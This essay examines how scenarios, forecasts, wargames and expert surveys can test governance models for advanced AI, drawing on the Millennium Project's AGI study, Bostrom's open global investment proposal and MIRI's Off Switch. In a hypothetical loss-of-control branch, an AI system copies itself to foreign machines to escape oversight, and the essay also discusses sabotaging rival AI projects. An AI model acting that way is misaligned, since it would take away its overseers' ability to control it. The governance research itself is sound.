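# Using scenarios to test governance models for advanced AI

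## What a governance scenario is and why it is written

A governance model for advanced AI is a proposal for who may develop it, who owns it, who verifies compliance and who can enforce a stop. A governance scenario describes what might happen if the world adopted one of these models, giving dates for events and explaining what causes them. Researchers write scenarios to examine the model, not to predict events.

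They do so because nobody can try the model first. A city can introduce a congestion charge for six months and then withdraw it, but a regime for AI that might escape human control cannot be tested that way. A small trial would also leave out what matters most, how rival states and companies behave when a great deal is at stake. The Millennium Project, a futures-research think tank founded in 1996, asked experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary) what trials or experiments could inform an international agreement. Their answers, in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), include a network of supranational laboratories for testing new systems. Yudong Yang of the Alibaba Research Institute thought trials worthwhile but doubted that lessons from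 one narrow field would carry over to AGI. An anonymous respondent, formerly of the OECD, wanted every proposed treaty stress-tested against many scenarios instead, including one in which a single person or group captures the new institutions.

Past regimes are a poor substitute for a trial of an AGI governance model. Some people surveyed by The Millennium Project asked why AGI regulation should work when the United Nations had failed to stop nuclear proliferation or the laying of land mines. Yet the Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) recommends that a UN agency for AGI learn from the verification rules of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. The futurist David Wood (2024), in *Dateline*, points out that advanced AI can speed up its own development, which earlier technologies could not. This is a reason to distrust both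 the past failures and the treaties as guides to governing AGI.

### Scenarios and their neighbours

Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, traces the use of the word "scenario" in planning to Herman Kahn's military studies at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. *Global Scenarios and Implications for Constructing Future Livestock Scenarios* (Glenn, 2006) defines a scenario as a story that connects the present to a future condition through plausible causes and effects, and that shows the decisions and events along the way. Much of what people call a scenario does not meet this definition. Glenn says a discussion of future possibilities is no more a scenario than a newspaper review of a play is the play, and he calls the numerical output of a computer model a projection.

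Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, uses the term "scenario" more broadly, to include a bare combination of assumptions such as "AGI in five years, and safety turns out to be hard". This is enough to classify possible futures but not to examine a governance model, because it leaves out details such as which official refused which order.

To see how a scenario differs from related concepts, suppose that a treaty creates an agency to license the training of large AI systems and inspect data centres.

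| Form | What it offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A causal path through dated events | In March 2029 inspectors find an unregistered data centre. The host government depends on the owner's taxes and turns them away. Two other members stop reporting their own sites, and by 2031 the agency's register covers half of the world's large data centres. |
| Forecast | The likelihood of a defined event by a given date | There is a 30% chance that a member state will refuse an inspection before the end of 2030. |
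| Plan | Steps that an actor intends to take | The agency will train 200 inspectors by June 2028 and visit every registered site once a year. |
| Wargame | A situation that changes with the players' decisions | Officials play the agency, the host government and two rivals. They learn of the unregistered site and choose their responses, and an umpire rules on the result. |
| Fiction | A story that owes the reader no account of causes | An inspector recognises the guard at the gate as her brother, and drives away. |

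A forecast that a government will turn inspectors away by the end of 2030 can be scored as right or wrong. A scenario about the same refusal can have every date wrong and still be right about why a government would do it. The distinction is less clear when writers build a story around the future they think most likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, explain that its pace is roughly their mode, the single most likely course. Their median date for AGI, by which they give it even odds of arriving, is somewhat later than the date in the story.

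Convergence Analysis treats scenarios and forecasts as complementary. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and no set of similar events exists for the arrival of transformative AI. Scenarios cannot supply a base rate, but they can help forecasters choose which questions to work on. For example, if the invented agency would survive one refused inspection but collapse after three at once, forecasters should estimate the chance of three at once.

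In a wargame, people other than the scenario's writer make the decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which the players' decisions shape events and are shaped by them. As an example of what a game can reveal, the handbook describes how Major General Grierson played through a war between Germany and France over five months in 1905. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34 because there were too few transports.

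For AI, RAND runs a looser kind of exercise in which officials talk through a crisis with a facilitator. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs that opened with intelligence of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Because the same opening can lead to either response, the writer of a scenario has to choose one or write both, and should explain why.

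Games also give scenario writers material. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials faced criminals who were exploiting a fictional government-backed model. The officials had no independent means of testing the model, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. A scenario writer could make that dependence the sole cause of a failure.

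Fiction is the hardest kind of writing to separate from governance scenarios. In Wood's story, an isolated AI narrates the end of humanity, and visiting aliens send its account back to 2024. Those details don't help anyone judge a governance model, but the story also describes a failure that an analyst can examine. A coalition wins pledges on independent audits and remote shutdown. Politicians sign without much interest and overlook violations, the secretive developers with the most money don't join, and one of them finishes first. A reader can question each of those steps, and especially what an audit rule could do about a developer who never joined.

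Wood jokingly calls the piece "self-unfulfilling", but there is a serious precedent for writing scenarios to prevent what they describe. Glenn recalls that analysts wrote scenarios of a third world war to find the points at which somebody could step in and stop it. Counting how many scenarios came true is therefore a bad way to judge them. Their "if this, then that" links still have to hold, and Glenn concedes that the form is weak here. Readers can absorb the writer's picture of cause and effect without noticing, and writers leave out dull connecting detail to keep the story interesting. In governance, the argument is often about those details, such as who pays the inspectors and who may overrule them.

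### Exploratory and normative scenarios

An exploratory scenario starts from the present and a set of assumptions, and follows events wherever they lead. A normative scenario starts from a desired future and describes how people could reach it. Glenn does not count a vision statement or an international declaration as a normative scenario, because it leaves out what would cause the desired future to come about. For example, Glenn and Gordon's (1999) scenario in *The world in 2050* begins with norms that Millennium Project participants had rated, and describes the technological successes and policies through which the world achieved them.

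An exploratory scenario about the invented agency would describe what follows when a member refuses an inspection. A normative scenario would start with every large data centre under inspection in 2035 and explain which governments had to agree, in what order and in return for what. A normative scenario differs from a plan because no single actor controls all the steps.

Kahn often worked with three scenarios: a surprise-free one that extended current trends, a worst case of mismanagement and bad luck, and a best case of good management and good luck. Critics objected that readers would take the surprise-free version for a prediction and act on it. Some futurists then moved to sets of four with no business-as-usual case. Readers are likely to misread any set of three in the same way, since the middle one looks like the sensible guess.

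### Deep uncertainty

Unlike a roulette player, people who choose a governance model for advanced AI do not know the odds of each outcome. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the various possibilities are, or how to weigh one outcome against another. Any one of these conditions is enough, and AI governance meets all three. People disagree about whether licensing slows a race or drives it into secrecy, how soon AGI will come, and how much concentration of power to accept in exchange for safety.

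The textbook way to choose between policies is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. This gives no agreed answer when people disagree about the values or the probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends searching for robust solutions while continuing to learn. A governance model's robustness is how well it performs across many different futures, not only the one people think most likely. Scenarios describe those futures. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five for this purpose, including some in which AI capabilities level off.

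### Three outcome branches

One design applies this thinking to a single governance model at a time. The writer holds the model fixed and writes three endings, or outcome branches.

In the loss-of-control branch, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The writer has to work out how the governance model fails. The invented agency might fail because a developer at the unregistered data centre trains a system that copies itself to machines abroad while diplomats are still arguing about access.

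In the mixed-success branch, humans keep control, but the model meets some of its stated aims and fails seriously on others. The writer asks which aims the model only partly achieves and who is worse off as a result. For example, the agency might keep every dangerous system under inspection but license only four companies in two countries, leaving the rest of the world to buy access on those companies' terms.

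The plausible-success branch is the closest to a normative scenario. The governance model meets its stated aims through steps that the actors could and might take, and the writer has to say what would have to go right. For example, the host government might let inspectors in because the treaty makes deliveries of AI chips conditional on inspection and the country cannot make the chips itself. A critic can then question whether the countries that export the chips would really withhold them from an ally.

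Kahn's trio and The Millennium Project's *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016) use a similar three-part design. Convergence Analysis pairs "threat models", which describe routes to existential catastrophe, with "theories of victory", which describe routes to avoiding it. These match the two outer branches fairly well, but the pairing has no obvious place for the middle branch, in which the governance model falls short without an existential catastrophe.

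Luck needs more care in this design than in Kahn's, where the best and worst cases differed in luck as well as in management. If the agency succeeds in one branch and fails in another only because a leak came a week earlier, the reader learns about leaks but very little about the agency. The design assigns no odds to the three branches, so they aren't necessarily equally likely. A model may be much more likely to fail than to succeed.

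### The Millennium Project's study

The Millennium Project took three years to go from collecting expert opinion to publishing scenarios. In the first phase, in 2023, it gathered the views of 55 AGI experts and thought leaders on 22 questions. Some were interviewed, some wrote answers, and staff compiled the views of others from their online statements. The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi, an online expert survey in which participants can see each other's answers and revise their own until the survey closes. It ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. According to The Millennium Project, it drew 338 people from 65 countries, about two-thirds of whom answered at least one question. Participants rated possible regulations and five global governance models.

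On 26 July 2024 The Millennium Project (2024) announced initial drafts of five scenarios running to 2035, by Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, Jose Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn. After peer review, the scenarios appeared on 15 August 2026 as the last part of a 169-page report, *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*. The Millennium Project (2026) presents them as alternative ways the transition to AGI could go well or badly, and in 2024 it promised a range "from failure to success". Neither account mentions three fixed endings for each governance model.

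The five scenarios are also easy to confuse with the five models in the survey. The Millennium Project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* even lists the study's final product as five governance models. A governance model is an arrangement and a scenario is a course of events, so one model can feature in many scenarios.

Goertzel, who wrote one of the study's draft scenarios and answered questions in its first phase, runs SingularityNET, the company that the survey named as an example of its decentralised model. This is a reason to examine closely what a scenario takes for granted, but not to dismiss it. The expert input dates from 2023 and the finished report from August 2026, a long gap in this field. Any step that rests on a 2023 judgement about the speed of AI progress needs checking against what has happened since.

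## What counts as a governance model

A scenario writer needs to know who does what when something goes wrong, and many proposals for governing AI leave this out. For example, under the proposal "Put AGI under the United Nations", the UN could build AGI itself or license companies to build it, and a refused inspection would mean something different in each case. If the writer fills gaps like this by guessing, the scenario tests the writer's guesses instead of the proposal.

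A proposal is specific enough for a scenario if it answers six questions:

1. Who may develop advanced AI?
2. Who owns the systems and the computers they run on?
3. Who verifies that developers follow the rules?
4. Who can enforce the rules, and how?
5. What triggers a stop?
6. What happens to countries and companies that stay outside?

The first four questions follow from the definition of a governance model. The question about triggers matters because an agency can have every power it needs and still act too late. The question about outsiders matters because they can cause an agreement to fail, as happens to the coalition's agreement in Wood's story.

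A governance model can specify that nobody owns an AGI. A scenario writer can then work out what happens when the AGI causes damage and there is no one to sue. A proposal that never mentions ownership leaves the question of who owns the AGI unanswered. Counting as a governance model doesn't make a proposal good, since a disastrous arrangement can also be specified in detail.

### The five models in the Millennium Project survey

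The Millennium Project described each of its five models to participants in a single sentence:

- A multi-stakeholder body, with businesses, academics and NGOs alongside governments, works with a set of narrow AI systems. Each system carries out particular governance functions and reports continually to the people in the body and to national agencies.
- A UN agency for AGI takes the lead, while the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme manage some of the functions.
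- AGI emerges from the interactions of many organisations and developers, such as SingularityNET, and no one owns it.
- A treaty puts the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision and gives all its members symmetric rights of access.
- A UN AI agency has one division for narrow AI, which includes frontier models (the most advanced systems of the day), and another for AGI alone.

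These sentences answer few of the six questions.

| Model | Develops | Owns | Verifies | Enforces | Stop trigger | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body | Blank | Blank | Narrow AI systems, reporting to people | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| UN agency with partners | Blank | Blank | One of four bodies, unclear which | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Decentralised development | Anyone | No one | Blank | Blank | Blank | There is no membership to refuse |
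| Supervised chips | Treaty members, at the centres | Blank | International supervisors | Blank | Blank | No access to the centres; otherwise blank |
| Two UN divisions | Blank | Blank | The division responsible | Blank | Blank | Blank |

The same study recommends regulations that would supply many of the missing details, at least for the UN models. Developers would have to prove that a system was safe before the UN certified the national licence. Software inside the AGI would audit it continuously, and authorised third parties would carry out unscheduled inspections. Governments and the UN could intercept chip deliveries to serious repeat offenders and control their electricity use. An AGI that did something unexpected would pause itself until the cause was found.

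Even with these additions, a writer would have to invent a good deal. The licensing questions covered only non-military systems, so no part of the arrangement would apply to a defence ministry's AGI. The automatic pause would stop one system, but development of others could continue. For the wider danger, the recommendations would have the UN watch for signs of superintelligence and suggest actions to its members, but would not give it the power to halt anything.

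Participants' comments show that some of the filled cells are weaker than they look. One liked the idea of using narrow AI systems as monitors but wondered which humans could oversee millions of AGI developments, and compared the job to one person running the world's air traffic control. Another thought a narrow system could track well-defined indicators but could not judge whether an AGI had violated an ethical principle. Participants also complained about the boundary between the UN agency's two divisions. The proposal describes little more than the agency's structure. Somebody would have to decide when a frontier model had become an AGI and transfer it from one division to the other, and the agency's first crisis could easily be a dispute over that decision.

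One participant wrote of the decentralised model, "No ownership means no accountability." Another foresaw free and trustworthy AGIs with little power alongside powerful corporate and government ones. Several expected decentralised development to happen whatever governments did, which, if they are right, makes it more a prediction than a proposal.

The survey also invited alternatives, and one participant proposed a model based on aviation that handles verification better than any of the five models. Each country would license and inspect under its own rules, and the UN would coordinate them. In aviation, licensing and inspection include testing mechanics, approving parts and examining pilots at least once a year.

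### Glenn's earlier list

Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, had already listed seven possible models and passed a short verdict on each.

| Model | Glenn's verdict | An important blank |
|---|---|---|
| An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization, with enforcement powers | Easiest to understand, but probably too static for AGI | What triggers a stop |
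| A scientific panel like the one on climate change, alongside treaties | Has not produced a governance system for the climate | Who enforces |
| An online collective intelligence system that governs through information | Useful for choosing and using an AGI, but no proof that information is enough to govern its evolution | What happens to a developer who ignores the information |
| Global coordinating committees, backed by national sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums | Flexible, but leaves developers too many ways to avoid the standards | Who verifies |
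| UN or professional standards as the basis for audits and licences | Would influence purchases, but needs all countries to ratify | What happens if one does not |
| Separate parts of the job for existing bodies in telecommunications, trade and intellectual property | Partly likely to happen, but would not cover every AGI | Who decides when the bodies disagree |
| A decentralised, semi-autonomous "TransInstitution" | Perhaps the most effective, but the hardest to establish because its component ideas are new | Almost everything |

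Two of these ideas reappeared in the survey. The UN agency with partners builds on the idea of dividing work among existing bodies, and the multi-stakeholder body is the TransInstitution combined with narrow AI systems.

Each verdict implies a short scenario but leaves out the events. "Too static" presumably means that AGI changes, the agency's rules no longer fit, and its members take too long to rewrite them. Without the events, a reader cannot tell whether a faster amendment procedure would fix the model.

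Glenn wants AGI governance to keep up with the technology, to be enforceable everywhere and to exist before AGI does. He thinks each condition looks unfeasible and meeting all three looks impossible, though he adds that people once thought the same about landing on the Moon. He also sketches a future in which a treaty authorises Interpol to freeze any unlicensed AGI, and any AGI that fails an audit but is not shut down. That provision specifies an enforcer and a trigger, so it is more useful to a scenario writer than most of the list. The writer would still have to work out how Interpol could freeze a system running in a country that has not signed the treaty.

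### Models and trajectories

A government, a company or a group of them can choose a governance model. A trajectory results when many of them choose separately and respond to one another. Research on AI governance often lists the two together.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four trajectories for advanced AI and the governance strategy behind each. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction likely if AI development continues on its present course.

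Their preferred trajectory, Off Switch and Halt, is the closest of the four to a global model that somebody could adopt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, and the Halt is a moratorium that uses it. Countries could build the Off Switch before agreeing whether to use it. Verification would rely heavily on tracking specialised chips, with inspections and checks of computer logs when monitors suspected a violation.

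Barnett and Scher suggest that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might control the switch. They leave the choice open, along with the chain of command, the trigger and the right balance between false alarms and missed dangers. But a scenario writer has to choose, because who controls the switch affects what happens. If the Security Council controls it, any permanent member can veto its use. If the US government does, China has to decide whether to obey.

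In the US National Project, the American government takes control of domestic AI development and races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts in every field. It then uses its lead to control AI development everywhere else. The US government can choose this plan, but the result depends on other actors too. Barnett and Scher's list of ways the project could fail includes China overtaking the United States, sabotage and war. The project is therefore a governance model for the United States, but only one part of a trajectory for the world.

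The description also leaves open who inside the project could stop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an answer without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as training a new model. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Either staff or leaders could call an emergency pause.

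Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to report capabilities well before they reach the level that forces a pause. Nobody has yet worked out what those levels should be, so a scenario writer would have a procedure but no numbers. She also wants the project to use its advantage over outsiders without violence or taking away its adversaries' sovereignty, but admits this may be impossible.

Light-Touch is a harder case. In this trajectory, governments leave AI development mostly to private companies, much as they did when Barnett and Scher wrote. The six questions have reasonably good answers: companies develop AI, their investors own it, and executives or boards decide when to stop. But nobody adopted this arrangement for the world. It resulted from many separate decisions, including decisions to do nothing. The list therefore needs a seventh question: who could adopt the arrangement, and by what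 act? A single government could pass a light-touch law, but that would not determine what other governments did.

Barnett and Scher know of no credible account of how Light-Touch could last. They can imagine it ending with one actor using a decisive lead to impose control, with defensive technology that keeps everyone safe, or with an international agreement and mutual monitoring. Light-Touch is therefore a good starting point for scenarios about several models, since the writer can then have somebody choose one.

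In the Threat of Sabotage model, great powers hold back one another's AI development by threatening to interfere with it. Spies do much of the verification, and a state acts when its rival crosses a red line that both sides understand. It may hack the rival's project, corrupt its model or, in the extreme case, destroy its data centres. The UN models in the survey include little detail on who enforces the rules.

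The arrangement is stable only if each side can detect and disrupt a dangerous project before the other finishes it. Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in rival governments. Sabotage might also stop working after a few rounds if each side learned from every attack and fixed the weakness it exploited.

States could drift into this situation without agreeing to anything, or they could negotiate it. They would then write down the red lines, allow monitoring as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights, and dismantle data centres so that cheating took longer. Barnett and Scher observe that the result would look much like an Off Switch. Only the negotiated version is a governance model. The unspoken version is a trajectory, though a scenario could include the meeting at which states turned it into a model.

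The distinction matters for a design with three outcome branches, because the writer holds the model fixed while events differ. A writer can easily do this with a signed treaty. But "Great powers successfully deter each other" already includes an outcome, so holding it fixed rules out some of the failures the scenario was meant to reveal.

### Open global investment and its rivals

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turns something close to Light-Touch into a proposal. One or more companies would develop AGI while people and governments around the world bought shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. When a reader objected that this sounded like letting companies do as they liked, Bostrom replied that governments would still govern, by regulating companies or entering partnerships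 with them rather than running an AGI project themselves.

In his worked example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells shares that carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. Anyone may buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may buy the others, and no country may hold more than perhaps 20% of the company. The US government could give AGI Corp a big lead by restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting AGI Corp buy those competitors.

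Bostrom's proposal goes further than most. It specifies who would develop and own AGI, and it makes the host government the main enforcer. Other countries can buy shares, regulate AGI products at home and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory if the United States breaks its promises. Verification is mostly unspecified, because Bostrom treats safety standards and monitoring as the other half of governance and leaves their details out of the paper.

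The proposal is also vague about what would trigger a stop, with one exception. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys. American data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries sent signed messages, so a large enough group could shut them down if Washington violated its contractual obligations to investors. This is the most detailed stop mechanism in the proposal, and its purpose is to protect investors' property. Against a dangerous AI system, the company can decline to build or release it and the host government can forbid it, but the proposal sets no threshold for either veto.

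Another reader doubted that the model could work in China, where property rights are weaker. Bostrom answered that this made a Chinese version less likely, not less desirable. That is a fair defence of the idea, but a plausible-success branch would still have to show foreign investors coming to trust the Chinese government. Wei Dai, a commenter on the paper, objected that the model would enrich founders and early investors who had, in his view, made catastrophe more likely. Bostrom thought it wrong to confiscate the gains of people who had followed the existing rules, though he was open to higher taxes. It is easy to write a mixed-success branch from this dispute, in which AGI is under control but much of the world is furious about who got rich.

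Bostrom compares his model with three others. A "Manhattan project for AGI" would be an American government programme, and it leaves many of the same details unspecified as Barnett and Scher's US National Project. A "CERN for AGI", named after the European physics laboratory, would be a joint project of several governments. An "Intelsat for AGI" would copy the intergovernmental satellite consortium in which countries invested, earned a return and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes.

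Intelsat has the most detailed ownership and voting rules for a writer to use, including a second chamber with one vote per country. Its history also shows that outsiders may set up a rival, as the Soviet Union and its allies did with Intersputnik. None of the four models would prevent a competing AGI project without a further agreement or a ban. Naming a historical project also does not settle what would make an AGI version of it stop.

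### Comparing models by criteria

Bostrom considers how each of these models would do on one criterion at a time, such as fairness, speed or legal security. He does not write scenarios for them.

To compare fairness, he uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. For a nationalised American project, in which every American has an equal stake and nobody else has one, he gets 0.96. The company is fairer by this measure, but the comparison leaves out voting power. If founders hold shares with a thousand votes each, control of AGI Corp could be far more concentrated than its ownership.

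Bostrom concludes that shareholders may have more legal security than treaty partners. He points out that the United States promised Britain continued cooperation on atomic energy after the Second World War, then ended it with the McMahon Act of 1946. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the Constitution protects property, including shares that foreigners own.

An overview on the forum LessWrong, *open global investment comparisons and critique*, turns the exercise into a table. It starts from Bostrom's opinions and fills many of the gaps with its own judgements, without marking which are which. These are some of its rows:

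| Criterion | Investment, one company | Investment, several companies | Manhattan | CERN | Intelsat | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents' openness to it | Medium | Medium-high | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Concentration of power | Low | Very low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Effect on international conflict | Reduces | Reduces | Increases | Reduces | Reduces | Baseline |
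| Time to set up | Months | Months | Years | Years | Years | None |
| Difficulty of protecting secrets | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Ability to enforce safety standards | Medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Low |

A table like this has advantages over scenarios. It covers six arrangements in the space a scenario needs to describe its first month, and readers who disagree can point to the cell they dispute. It also makes trade-offs easy to see. The government-led projects do better on enforcing safety standards but worse on almost everything to do with getting started.

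But the table leaves out the causes behind its ratings. Open global investment "reduces" conflict only if rival powers buy shares and believe that Washington will honour them, and Bostrom expects the effect to be marginal at present. His model scores better on safety than the status quo even though he leaves the safety rules to others, so the score is for rules that nobody has written. The rows are also unweighted, although set-up time is likely to matter much more to someone who expects AGI within two years than to someone who expects it in twenty.

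The cells also have no dates, which matters most in the row on concentration of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. The first project to develop superintelligence could gain enough of an advantage to become a world government in all but name. Its chief executive might then outwit or ignore the board, because nobody has designed or tested corporate governance as a check on political power. The table's "low" entry may be right for an ordinary year but badly wrong for the year in which a project gains that advantage.

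Forethought does not think this settles the choice of model. One complication is that a private company is also the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because its government has an army and can take it over. Forethought expects the government to do this hastily and without involving other countries. It therefore leans towards starting with a government-led project run by a coalition of democracies, under a temporary arrangement that members must later renegotiate. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. A scenario can follow a company through its first good years, a sudden leap in capability and a rushed nationalisation, while a table can only show one of those stages or an average of them.

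### Is a pause a governance model?

A pause on building AGI does not count as a governance model if the term covers only ways of building it. The LessWrong table has no column for an arrangement under which nobody builds AGI, which fits Bostrom's purpose of comparing ways to govern AGI development. Bostrom told a reader who wanted development stopped that open global investment was presumably not the way to stop it.

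A governance model sets out who may develop advanced AI, and "nobody, for now" is a possible answer. A bare call for a pause answers that question but none of the others a model must address, so it doesn't count as a governance model. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch does address the others, so it has a better claim to be one. They divide a Halt into an emergency response, a pause of months to years and a moratorium of years or longer. They also consider whether the United States could stop first and negotiate afterwards, which they think depends on how far ahead of China it is.

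Anyone proposing a pause has to explain what would end it, a question that other models can avoid. Barnett and Scher would resume development once humanity had justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe. They think the necessary research could take decades and that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap. They do not say who would decide that the condition had been met. A scenario writer would find that question hard to answer, because companies would be waiting to restart and governments would suspect one another of having already done so.

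Barnett and Scher also leave most of what happens during the moratorium for later. Some narrow AI, for example in medicine, could continue, and an international project, perhaps modelled on CERN, might eventually develop advanced AI slowly. That project would need owners, inspectors and a rule for stopping, so a scenario about a long Halt may have to become one about a CERN for AGI halfway through. Barnett and Scher accept that their preferred course is "not a complete strategy", which is a reason for researchers to work out the rest of it rather than exclude it. If researchers excluded pauses, they would compare only ways of building AGI and could not find that building it was a mistake.

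## How expert judgement enters a scenario

A scenario writer often has to work out how a government would act, for example when inspectors arrive at an unregistered data centre. She will usually ask experts, who can help in three ways. They can raise an issue the scenario should cover, such as whether inspectors may enter a military site. They can judge how likely an event is or how well a measure would work. They can also tell a causal story, for example that the finance ministry needs the data centre's taxes, so it overrules the foreign ministry and the inspectors are refused entry.

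Experts can contribute causal stories, issues or probabilities, and each way of consulting them is better at producing some of these than others. A causal story can go into a scenario with little change. An issue only shows that something is missing, and a probability doesn't include the reasoning behind it.

| Method | Issues | Judgements | Causal stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and open questions | Many | Hard to compare, since people answer in their own terms | Short ones |
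| Delphi survey | Mostly those the organisers chose | Many people rate the same items | Fragments, in the comments |
| Closed workshop | Many, within the background paper's limits | Seldom counted | Longer ones, which others can challenge on the spot |
| Forecasting panel | Few | Precise, and possible to score later | Brief reasons for a number |
| Role-play | Some that nobody expected | None | Whole sequences of moves and responses |

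### Fifty-five people and 22 questions

In the first phase of its study, the Millennium Project mainly looked for issues. Its steering committee on AGI read articles, conference proceedings and online sources, then wrote 22 questions. The committee picked 55 experts and thought leaders from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia, and invited them to answer whichever questions they preferred.

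Fewer than half of the 55 experts gave interviews. In November 2023, The Millennium Project (2023) told its planning committee that it had interviewed about 25 people and "documented" another 30, through written answers and statements they had made online. When it announced the finished report, it described interviews with all 55. The difference matters to anyone looking for causal stories, because an interviewer can ask how the other side would respond, and statements collected online don't allow such follow-up questions.

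A scenario writer can use the questions even without the answers. One is what disruptions could complicate enforcement, and another is whether some attempts to govern AGI might be counterproductive. Such a disruption or a counterproductive attempt could become an event in a loss-of-control branch.

The experts also disagreed about the path to AGI. Yoshua Bengio saw a significant probability that superhuman AI was a few years away. Stuart Russell thought the missing ideas would take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI. Geoffrey Hinton expected general-purpose AI within 20 years and would not rule out five. The pace of progress is therefore a critical uncertainty, a factor that greatly affects the outcome and whose course nobody knows. But the interviews don't show how many experts hold each view, because the committee chose the interviewees, who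 then chose their questions.

A few answers contain a causal story. Goertzel expected developers to build a roughly human-level AGI by joining components that mostly existed already. That system would rewrite and improve itself, and superintelligence would soon follow. The story leaves out what governments and rival companies do while the system improves itself, so the scenario writer would still have to work that out.

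### How the Delphi survey worked

In an ordinary Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers then show them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, often several times. The aim is to let people learn from one another without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the result. A Real-Time Delphi, which The Millennium Project used, replaces these rounds with a single questionnaire in which experts can keep revising their answers.

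Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. They found that Delphi groups usually made more accurate judgements than ordinary discussion groups or a plain average of separate answers, but did not consistently beat other structured methods. These findings apply to questions that have a right answer, whereas nobody can yet check a rating of how effective a UN agency for AGI would be. Participants may also move towards the majority because it is the majority, and the published final ratings do not show who changed their minds or why.

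The organisers asked survey participants to rate the five governance models and 41 possible requirements for governing AGI, and then to describe a model of their own. The organisers had based the list of requirements on the first phase, so participants mostly judged issues that others had already selected.

Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. They gave 2,109 numerical or written answers, about nine each. The other 109 could read the proposals without rating them.

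Published totals for the study differ slightly. The survey report says 113 people gave no answer, but subtracting the 229 who answered from the 338 participants leaves 109. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) gives 335 participants, not 338. De Gruyter Brill, which publishes a book based on the study, describes a panel from 47 countries. The people named in the survey report's appendix come from 47 countries, so the publisher probably counted those who answered, while the project counted everyone who signed in. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but 229 is the number to use because people who only read the survey contributed no judgement.

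The Millennium Project recruited participants through its national branches and other contacts, seeking diplomats, lawyers, futurists and ethicists as well as AGI experts. It also posted the invitation and access code on its website, so anyone interested could join. Among those who gave their sex, 76% were men. About 39% of participants were European and 3% African. The appendix lists a dozen people from Bulgaria and four from all of Africa, which probably reflects where the project had active contacts.

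Surveying people from a broad range of fields has advantages. For example, a diplomat may know more than a computer scientist about whether a treaty on chips would hold. But the project did not publish the ratings by profession, so readers cannot tell whether the diplomats thought such a treaty would hold. The participants also included Glenn and Cordeiro, who each later wrote one of the study's scenarios. Two people could hardly change the totals, but their participation means the survey was not wholly independent of the scenarios that drew on it.

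### What the ranking can bear

Between 179 and 190 people rated each model, well below the 229 who answered something.

| Model | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | Total | Published share rating it high or very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body with narrow AI | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 51% |
| UN agency with partners | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 47% |
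| Decentralised development | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 45% |
| Supervised chips | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 42% |
| Two UN divisions | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41% |

Ninety people rated the multi-stakeholder body's effectiveness high or very high and 89 did not, a majority of 50.3%. The published figure of 51% comes from rounding up the percentages for "high" and "very high" before adding them.

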